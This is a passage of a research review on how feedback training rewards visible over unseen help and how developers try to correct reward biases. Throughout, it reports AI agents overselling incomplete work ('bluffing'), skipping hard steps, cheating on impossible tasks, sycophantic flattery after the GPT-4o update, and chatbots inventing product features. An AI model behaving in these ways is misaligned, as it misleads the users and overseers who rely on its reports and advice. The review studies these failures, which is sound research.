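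The parts that agents skipped tended to be tricky ones whose completion wasn't immediately apparent. This is the closest the report comes to showing a loss of invisible help. However, the parts of a job that are hard to check are often also the hardest to do, so an agent that only avoided difficulty would skip much the same parts. The report also covers only work that Greenblatt had requested and later found missing. He would have had no reason to notice if an agent missed a chance to prevent an outage that nobody had asked about.

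Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning rewarded the wrong behaviour on hard-to-grade tasks, where an agent that quietly skips a step may score better than one that attempts it and visibly fails. He thinks the resulting apparent-success-seeking is mostly a mix of habits that scored well in training, whereas reward-seeking involves a belief about the grader. He also suggests that training may have penalised long runs or cut them off, since Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, the 200,000 tokens of text it could handle at once. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large, and he attributes most of its improvement to that. He accepts that many of his examples could reflect limited ability instead of a bad habit.

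One reader replied that this account was too mild, because the behaviour looks like models doing their best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. Another was more concerned that, even if developers fixed the overselling, models might still fail at the hardest problems while producing solutions that look good to people and to the models themselves. Asking such a model whether it had finished would not help, since it would sincerely answer yes.

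Greenblatt used these models in an unusual way, giving them very hard tasks that were difficult to check and often leaving them to run unsupervised for long periods. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see far less of these problems. Researchers who took up his idea had an AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling in about 2% of them. They did not measure laziness, because a transcript seldom proves that an agent neglected something. Another analysis counted how often developers corrected the agent or pushed back in 20,574 sessions, so it missed any fault that the developers did not notice. Both methods are much better at finding false claims and visible failures than at finding help that an agent never gave.

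Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. The forecast assumes tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in areas where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

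There is little good evidence yet on whether newer models are better. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin. Greenblatt, judging from public documents, guessed that it was somewhat but not hugely better. He pointed out that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. The study of 8,600 sessions included several models, but people used them for different work, so its figures can't show which ones oversell less.

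### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update is more informative about causes than a user's report, because the company knows what it changed in training. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the clicks probably made the shift toward flattery worse.

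The clicks were of some use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they record a user's opinion soon after reading. An answer that talks an angry person out of sending a rash message may annoy them that evening, even if it later turns out to have saved a friendship. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

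OpenAI tested the update before release but missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations of behaviour, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between paired answers and their usage. This was little independent reassurance, because clicks had also supplied part of the training reward, and an evaluation based on the same users' first impressions misses the same problems. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

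The episode supports the claim that training teaches models to do what graders reward, but the update bundled several changes, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the clicks from the rest. The behaviour was also flattery, which differs from visible help.

### Rankings by user vote

Public rankings allow outsiders to compare many released models at once. Chatbot Arena turns visitors' votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added the style of the answers to that formula:

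$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\right)$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The list $z$ contains the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and $\gamma$ contains the weight of each difference. LMSYS measured differences relative to the total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The fitted weight was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any kind of formatting. If two models are equally strong, being one unit longer on the scaled measure raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

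The table shows how some models' ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for length, formatting or both.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small versions of larger models, had ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus, but they ranked below it when LMSYS controlled for both length and formatting. The top model kept its place, so style did not fully explain the rankings. The middle columns don't separate the effects of length and formatting, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. For example, the weight for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS ignored length and 0.031 when it controlled for length.

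The adjustment shows that style contributed more to some models' positions than to others'. But as with length-controlled AlpacaEval, the adjusted order is not the true order of quality. LMSYS points out that working through the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that adjusts for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

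In 2025 the site, now called Arena, added emojis and emotional tone to the factors its ranking adjusts for. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Strongly negative answers also did slightly better than neutral ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

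The experimental Llama 4 model had already caused a dispute. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, arranged to rank the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick separately, and changed its rules. A September 2025 policy from the site, then called LMArena, allows only generally available models.

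Zhang and colleagues warn that models can climb such rankings by exploiting voters' taste for formatting. In the Llama 4 episode, Meta tuned a model for human preference and entered it in a contest decided by votes. The episode is weaker evidence about feedback training in general, because the statement doesn't describe how Meta tuned the model. We also can't tell from the votes whether the tuned version lost any benefit that voters couldn't see.

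### Credit for mistakes that never happen

Arena's newer ranking of agents is a clearer example of a score that didn't count invisible help. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents by what happens in real working sessions, such as users' approvals, complaints and corrections. It assigns models to sessions at random, so a model can't rank higher just because people choose it for easier jobs.

One score, for steerability, measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. The score was flawed because, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains, an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. If one agent made ten mistakes and fixed nine, and another made one and failed to fix it, the first would score 90% and the second 0%. Yet both would leave one mistake unfixed, and the second agent's user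 would have only one mistake to point out instead of ten.

On 30 September 2026 Arena began to score every turn it could judge, so an agent now gets credit for needing no correction. Twelve days later it changed its score for how quickly agents recovered from failed commands, which had covered only sessions in which a command failed. The score now counts failures per command, which rewards agents for avoiding failures.

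These scores were used for ranking, and there is no evidence that a developer trained a model on them. But if a developer had used the old formulas as a reward, agents would have received reward for conspicuous fixes and none for avoiding the mistakes. Arena could repair the formulas because a program can count the turns without mistakes in the record. If a log repair prevents an outage at a web shop, there is no such entry to count, and the repair would look like any other edit.

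The same sessions offer some support for Greenblatt's account. Arena finds that when a user asks for several things at once, agents usually cover them all, and when they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents incomplete work as complete when it could have disclosed the gap, which Arena calls "bluffing". In October, Arena launched an Alignment Index that counts "deceptive completion" and other failures.

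### Frontier models' dense prose

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that the wording of the newest models has become compressed and difficult. If feedback training simply favoured generous explanations, these models should be easy to follow, if long-winded. The researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, and counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These features include stacks of three or more nouns, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects given verbs normally reserved for people or animals, as when an asymmetry "bites".

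All nine leading models used more of these lifeless subjects, and more unusual word sequences, than comparable human writing such as film subtitles and student essays. Most also stacked more nouns together and placed grammatically connected words further apart. Clark and colleagues then translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. The difficult features generally became rarer, so plainer wording had been available. Machine translation tends to make any text plainer, but it changed the output of small Llama models much less, so this tendency probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

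Clark and colleagues suggest that the cause is training that rewards correctness and brevity, with no human reader to object to the wording. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. When they added a penalty for length, the model increasingly chose the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, for example by dropping an optional "that". It did the same in similar phrases that were not in its training. The effect spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when training did not constrain the model to stay close to its starting point.

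In the version without a length penalty, nothing limited drift, so some runs always chose the short phrasing, some never did, and others fell in between. Rewarding correct sentences therefore did not by itself produce a consistent preference for short phrasing. The explanation also requires some pressure for brevity, and Clark and colleagues could not observe how strongly frontier developers apply it.

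They also counted difficult features without testing whether people understood the text. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to measuring the effect on readers. They trained a model on eye-tracking records to predict reading times, then compared 496 human-written articles with AI rewrites of the same content. The rewrites had a higher predicted reading time per word but fewer words, so their predicted total reading time was slightly lower. Dense prose may therefore take no longer to read overall, but predicted reading times don't show whether readers understand the text.

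These findings count against the idea that training always pushes models toward more explanation, but they are compatible with the broader idea that training neglects whatever the grader does not detect. A clear sentence is visible help to a human rater but invisible to a program that checks only whether the final answer is correct, and a length penalty encourages the model to sacrifice it. Clark and colleagues think compression is more likely to come from automatically checked rewards than from human feedback, which tends to favour longer answers. Both pressures could affect the same message, producing a long list of completed steps that are each hard to understand.

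The broader version risks explaining any result. Developers train current models with many graders, so anyone can attribute wordy answers to the raters and terse ones to the tests after seeing the result. In a fair test, researchers would train one copy of a model on raters' judgements and another on automatic checks with a length penalty, after predicting which would write more clearly. The Olmo 3 family offers a rough substitute. The base model's texts had slightly more difficult features than their translated paraphrases, and the gap was larger for the instruction-following model and largest for the reasoning model. That order fits the prediction, but the three versions differ in much more than their graders.

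Newer models don't always write more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. Clark and colleagues point out that developers can also reward clear communication, which would make clarity visible to the grader again. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic did this.

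## Tests of remedies that correct the reward

When a grader over-rewards length or another showy feature, developers can try to remove the excess from the reward before training on it. Most published attempts target length, because a program can count it exactly. They usually shorten answers, but it is much harder to tell whether the model then helps people more.

### From a price per token to separate scores

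The simplest correction charges a fixed price for every token. Max Lamparth and colleagues use this version in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

$R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ is the number of points deducted per 100 tokens. At $\lambda = 4$, a 500-token report on the export button loses 20 points and a 50-token note loses 2, regardless of their content. *RRM* (2024) describes a variant that adds a length penalty to DPO's training objective. According to Lamparth and colleagues, in one summarisation test of that variant, models trained with the penalty beat the reference summaries about 45% of the time, compared with 56% for models trained without it.

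*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a fixed penalty per token assumes every extra token inflates the score by the same amount. But a reward model's scores may rise with length up to about 100 tokens and then level off. A penalty that suits short answers would then be too large for long ones.

Post-hoc calibration avoids this problem by fitting a curve of score against length. The developer scores a large set of answers, estimates the average score at each length, and subtracts from each answer's score the average for its length. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. It can also go wrong if scores rise with length only because answers to prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher. Suppose that trend is 1 point per 100 words, and the reward model gives equal scores to two tax guides that differ by 100 words.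 The correction then lowers the longer guide's score by a point relative to the shorter one's.

Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of error when they tested calibration on five reward models. Calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts in the AlpacaEval set, but the correlation grew slightly among 64 answers to the same prompt. They also tested a method from Fein and colleagues that finds and removes the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long from short answers to the same prompt.

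| Average over five reward models | No correction | Calibration | Removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of correlation within a prompt, school maths | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the highest-scoring maths answer | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Some models changed more than the averages did. Calibration turned one Skywork model's slight preference for longer answers (0.088) into a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.228). It also lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model on the maths problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

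The correlation across prompts can also fail to show a correction's effect. In Fein and colleagues' own tests, removing the length direction from the three Skywork models reduced the correlation within prompts but did not significantly change the correlation across them. The answers that the corrected models chose won slightly more than half of their comparisons with the original choices. AllenAI's model already slightly preferred shorter answers within a prompt. Correcting it made its choices worse, and they won only 46.2% of their comparisons.

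Another approach separates length from quality while the reward model is being trained. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that doesn't. Developers discard the length output before they train the policy. This almost eliminated the correlation with length, and the resulting policies improved. In a later re-implementation, however, the policy won 28% of its comparisons against an ordinary one and lost 31%. Its answers were also shorter (206 tokens against 261), and the comparison did not control for length. A variant that keeps the length output and learns how much to weight it for each prompt won 37% and lost 28%. This is consistent with the evidence that longer answers are sometimes better.

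*RRM* adds comparisons that include answers to other prompts, so that the reward model can't rely on features that are the same regardless of the question. This targets length and, in principle, headings and bold type. The length-controlled win rate of a policy trained this way rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### Rescaling within a group of answers

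Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that subtracting a length penalty from the reward lets a model raise its reward by writing less, even if its answers get worse. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty is 0.6 times the answer's length relative to the average. A correct answer of twice the average length then scores −0.2, which is lower than the −0.06 for a wrong answer of a tenth of the average length. In their experiments, subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

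Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward instead. It relies on the groups of answers that GRPO samples for each prompt:

$$\hat R(x, y_i) = R(x, y_i)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. A wrong answer still earns 0, however short it is. At $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for maths and code, a correct answer keeps 75% of its reward at average length and 60% at twice that length. Because the average comes from answers to the same prompt, the model is not penalised when a hard question needs a long answer.

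For chat, Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B model on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a Skywork reward model as the grader.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while GR³ scored slightly higher with almost no increase in length. So the extra 1,165 tokens were unnecessary for the gain, at least by the benchmark's measure. An AI judge assigns the Arena-Hard scores, which are not adjusted for length. A judge biased toward long answers would have favoured ordinary GRPO, so length bias can't explain GR³'s higher score. But the judge and the reward model may share other biases, such as toward formatting or confident wording,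 and the rise from 77.2 to 92.8 may partly reflect those.

Answers to maths problems can be checked without relying on anyone's taste. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ got 60.1% right using 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. Most of those tokens are reasoning, so this is better evidence about how efficiently the model reasons than about how it reports to users.

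The coefficient for chat was 0.00133, which takes 0.13% off the reward of an answer of average length and 0.27% off one twice as long. Such a small penalty can matter because GRPO divides each difference in reward by the spread of rewards within the group. If eight answers have nearly the same reward, a very small difference caused by length can determine which of them training reinforces.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result for GR³ in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. Compared with training on the reward alone, GR³ made answers about a third shorter and kept 75.5% of the quality gain on one model and 70.2% on another. They were promoting a rival method and used different tests. In their main comparison on the smaller model, they also set $\alpha$ to 0.3, more than 200 times the value that Li and colleagues chose for chat. However, on that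 model GR³ lost some of the gain at every value of $\alpha$ they tried.

Part of the loss occurs because rescaling moves some answers across the group's average reward, which reverses whether training encourages or discourages them. Suppose four answers earn 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, and the one that earned 0.78 is 1.8 times as long as each of the others. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the rescaled rewards are 0.64, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.59. The second-best answer is now the worst, so training discourages it. The answer that earned 0.76 moves from below the group's average to above it, so training encourages it. Weng and colleagues found that GR³ reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers with graded scores, but for only 0.3% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

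Their own method first uses quality alone to decide which answers are above average, then gives a bonus to the shorter ones among them. A short answer that the grader does not rate above average therefore gets no bonus, though the grader's other biases remain. The method kept 102.0% and 98.4% of the quality gain with answers about 32% shorter.

### Replacing one bias with another

Lamparth and colleagues' term *reward bias substitution* describes what can happen to those other biases. A developer reduces the reward's reliance on one feature, training exploits a correlated feature instead, and true quality does not improve. They classify corrections by what happens to quality and to the other showy features:

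| | Other showy features stay the same | Another showy feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| True quality is unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

To produce a case of substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and a penalty per token. They trained four copies at each of three penalty levels. They then asked the models trivia questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

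| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct trivia answers | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At the highest penalty, the model was also more confident and more often wrong, and its confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of this. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who tracked only that and answer length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

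The extra confidence probably arises because reward models already score hedged answers lower, and a per-token penalty further reduces the reward for hedging. Hedging a doubtful answer can be invisible help, because a grader that can't check the answer sees only weaker wording.

The fall in accuracy is harder to explain, because a trivia answer needs only a few words. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52% at the largest penalty. Lamparth and colleagues used one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and they did not test whether the reward for the trained model's answers depended more on confidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that confidence replaced length. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a test by other researchers in which a model trained with a length penalty became overly cautious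 and refused too much, so the side effects may differ.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers often check a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it picks the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot use any score computed from such a set to reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it.

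The proof imagines four developers with the same reward, the same correction and the same test set, but different starting models. In their example, features vary along bell curves, and removing one unit of reward for length changes the average of any other feature by

$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drift. If longer answers tend to be better ($\rho = 0.5$), removing the reward for length lowers quality. If they tend to be worse ($\rho = -0.5$), it raises quality. The test set is the same for all four developers and does not reveal $\rho$, so it can't distinguish their results.

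The theorem shows only that these scores can fail. In one experiment that the paper cites, reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of policies trained on those models. There is also an exception if the test answers come from the starting model, because a developer can then reweight those answers to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

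Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting rewards and found none with enough evidence to establish that the correction succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them that evidence comes from the new tests of calibration and of Fein and colleagues' method. Twelve reported that the trained policy improved, but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy. This is a demanding standard, and many of the methods may work well. But none of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the experiment with trivia questions.

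The proposed remedy is to measure the trained policy's answers. A developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compares their answers for quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. To save compute, the developer can instead use each reward to select the best of many answers from the same model. The developer repeats the comparison with at least two different starting models, because the proof shows that the outcome can depend on the starting model. If the correction lowered quality, the developer tries weaker ones. If a weaker correction improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

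Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify the outcome if the developer can measure true quality and has listed every showy feature that matters. The comparison can therefore rule out substitution only among the listed features. For invisible help, measuring quality is the harder requirement. If the quality scores come from another grader that misses the log repair, the comparison will not detect a loss of such repairs.

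### What a length penalty can do for unseen help

Removing the reward for a showy feature does not create a reward for an unseen benefit. The table extends the invented example from the opening section, in which 50% of answers contain invisible help before training. It adds the share of answers with invisible help after a perfect correction of the reward and under a penalty that makes answers with visible help a quarter as likely instead of four times as likely.

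| In the starting model, the two kinds of help occur | Reward for visible help | No reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly apart | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| Mostly together | 68% | 50% | 32% |

A perfect correction returns invisible help to its starting level, which is an improvement only if the original reward had reduced it. A penalty on visible help can raise invisible help above that level if the two compete, but lowers it if they rise and fall together.

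Weng and colleagues' results include a real case in which controlling length did not restore a lost ability. One of their benchmarks uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions, while another has an AI judge compare pieces of creative writing. These are the scores for GLM-4.7-Flash, the larger of their two models:

| | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
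| Before training | 53.0 | 47.5 |
| Training on the reward model alone | 40.1 | 80.6 |
| With GR³ | 36.6 | 78.8 |
| With Weng and colleagues' method | 39.0 | 81.8 |

Training on the reward model greatly improved the writing, according to the judge, but made the model worse at following instructions, and neither length correction reversed that loss. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 29.2 on instruction following before this training, 26.9 after training on the reward model, and 33.1 after training with an AI judge that used a rubric instead. Following instructions is not always invisible help, since a careful grader could notice it. But the comparison suggests that developers have to reward a neglected quality to restore it.

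A length penalty still saves readers time and developers money, and GR³ shows that much of the growth in length under ordinary training can be unnecessary. The penalty also directly rewards leaving out a paragraph that the reader did not need, which is a form of invisible help. But a fixed penalty rewards leaving out a needed warning just as much. Methods that favour brevity only among high-scoring answers reduce that risk to the extent that the grader would notice the missing warning.

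A penalty may also free some effort for unseen work, although most of the freed effort is likely to go elsewhere. In the model of a fixed effort budget described earlier, an agent that gives equal weight to its score and to true value can divide its effort between three tasks: a repair that counts toward both, padding that counts only toward the score, and a search for unseen faults that counts only toward true value. Each task has the same weight wherever it counts. The agent spends 67% of its effort on the repair and about 17% on each of the others. If the developer stops rewarding the padding, the repair gets 80% and the search gets 20%.

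A per-token penalty can even discourage an agent that does repair the log from telling the owner. At $\lambda = 4$, a 20-token sentence about the repair loses the agent 0.8 points. If the sentence raises the grader's score by more than that, the agent still gains by including it. But a grader that cannot tell whether the repair was useful may give no credit, and training would then favour leaving the sentence out.

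## Tests of remedies that change what the grader sees, and when

A length penalty doesn't reward the web shop's log repair, because the grader still doesn't notice it. Developers could instead delay the rating until the repair has had an effect, work out what the grader overlooked, or use a grader that reads the code. They could also reward good habits where graders can see them and hope that the habits carry over to unchecked work.

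### Rating the outcome

Most feedback comes too early to reflect consequences. As *Feedback by Design* (2026) points out, RLHF mostly uses coarse signals about single replies, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) test *hindsight feedback*, which a rater gives after learning how the advice turned out. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so they simulate them. A simulated customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then predicts the result, for example whether a television has the resolution the customer needed, and the customer rates the service after learning the result.

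In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer has to ask about the features. Each customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The researchers score the customer's decision with a measure of true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

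A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and predicted the outcomes. The researchers used PPO to train a separate small Llama-2 chatbot on each kind of feedback. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, true utility reached 0.18.

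The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two Llama-3 chatbots trained with DPO. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
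|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. But the chatbot trained on immediate feedback often claimed features that the products lacked, and these false claims were much of what hindsight exposed. The study is therefore stronger evidence about deception than about neglected help.

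It does include one kind of invisible help, telling a customer that none of the products is suitable. A customer who takes this advice avoids a utility of −1 but buys nothing. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so their second rating could not reflect the bad purchase they had avoided. The training comparisons could still reward such advice, because the simulated customer compared two shops, and the other shop might have sold them an unsuitable product.

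### Wrong and missing outcomes

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation can still improve training. A chatbot can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change a predicted outcome if the simulator isn't given the conversation. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the predictions became less accurate, but utility after PPO was still 0.12.

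Consistent errors in the simulator can still train the wrong behavior. Suppose the log repair earns 10 points whenever the simulator predicts that the disk would have filled without it. If the simulator predicts this in 30% of sessions, the repair earns 3 points on average. If it never does, the repair earns nothing, and if it predicts outages from harmless code, the agent earns credit for preventing outages that would not have happened. A shopping simulator only has to establish whether a product has a listed feature, which is far easier than predicting what will happen on a server over the next month. A simulator for coding would also have to read the agent's work, so an agent might influence its predictions with reassuring comments in the code.

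A simulation must also stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps can change the measured difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. If a step is a day, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and daily rewards run from 0 to 1, the most anybody could earn is 10 points. Stopping after 10 days leaves an error of at most 3.1 points, and stopping after 30 days leaves at most 0.4. The error shrinks so quickly because this choice of $\gamma$ gives an outage on day 30 only 4% of the weight of an outage today. For pension advice, $\gamma$ would have to be much closer to 1 and the simulation much longer.

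Customers who see the true outcome of a purchase may still not learn that they missed a better option. In a failure case from the paper, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models have them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have learned that its racks adjust, but not that a cheaper model's racks do too. Liang and colleagues attribute this to *partial hindsight*, which reveals nothing about the products the customer didn't buy. They also tested a version that reveals everything.

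Prevention has the same problem. A shop owner who learns that the server ran normally all month still doesn't know that the log repair kept it running. To credit the repair, they would need to compare two simulated months, one with the repair and one without.

### Working out what the rater believed

A developer could also leave the ratings as they are and interpret them differently. In the theory of raters who see only part of the work, a learner that knew the rater's exact beliefs could recover some invisible help, but it needed a probability for every possible session. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Patrick Forré (2025) replace those probabilities with a list of features, such as whether code works or has a security hole. The rater's score and the true value are then

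$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_i b_i R_i, \qquad G = \sum_i f_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is how much the rater values feature $i$, $b_i$ is how strongly they believe it is present, and $f_i$ is how strongly it really is present.

Suppose a rater gives working code 5 points but gives −3 to working code in which they notice a security hole, so the hole must be worth −8. Later the rater gives 5 to working code with a hole they overlooked. An ordinary learner would take this as evidence that security holes are harmless. A learner that knows what the rater overlooked can attribute the 5 points to the working code and correct the score to −3.

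Lang and Forré prove that this works for every session if the true features of each possible session can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater has believed in. The rater must therefore sometimes believe that each feature that ever occurs is present. In one of their examples, a rater scores four pieces of code and never notices a vulnerability, so the scores fit any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Adding a fifth piece, in which the rater does notice a vulnerability, settles the value, even though they still miss the one in another piece. The features must also occur in different combinations. If the rater notices security holes only alongside syntax errors, and always in the same proportion, the developer can't work out the value of each from the scores without already knowing something about how the two values are related.

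This result is attractive for invisible help because if a rater notices and rewards a log repair in a few sessions, the learner can credit the same kind of repair in sessions where nobody notices it, without the agent having to advertise the repair. However, the method needs information about both what happened in a session and what the rater believed happened. Lang and Forré propose using a capable language model's internal activity to represent the real features of a session. To represent the rater's beliefs, they suggest showing the same model only what the rater saw, prompting it to think like a typical rater, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

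The first suggestion, which is close to ordinary RLHF, is to fit the reward model to the material the rater saw, then apply it to the full session. This suits cases where the rater did not see some of the information, such as a file they never opened. If they opened the file and misunderstood it, a reward model that read it correctly would not reproduce their mistake, so developers would need one of the other two methods. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. Their guarantee also relies on numerical scores and can fail with the pairwise comparisons that developers usually collect.

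### Graders that inspect the work

A grader that examines the code itself has less need to guess. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automated tests with the judgement of project maintainers and finds that maintainers would reject many proposed changes that pass the tests. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader intended to apply a reviewer's standards at scale. Its benchmark, from the data company Surge AI, contains 60 software tasks by senior engineers, 38 of them set in private production code. Each task has a hidden list of criteria, usually about 22, and notes on what to look for.

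The grader is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, working as an agent. It reads the session record, inspects and runs the code, and in some tasks opens the application in a browser. It uses test results as evidence, not as the score. Each criterion has one or more of eight labels, six of which are shown in the table. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious grades.

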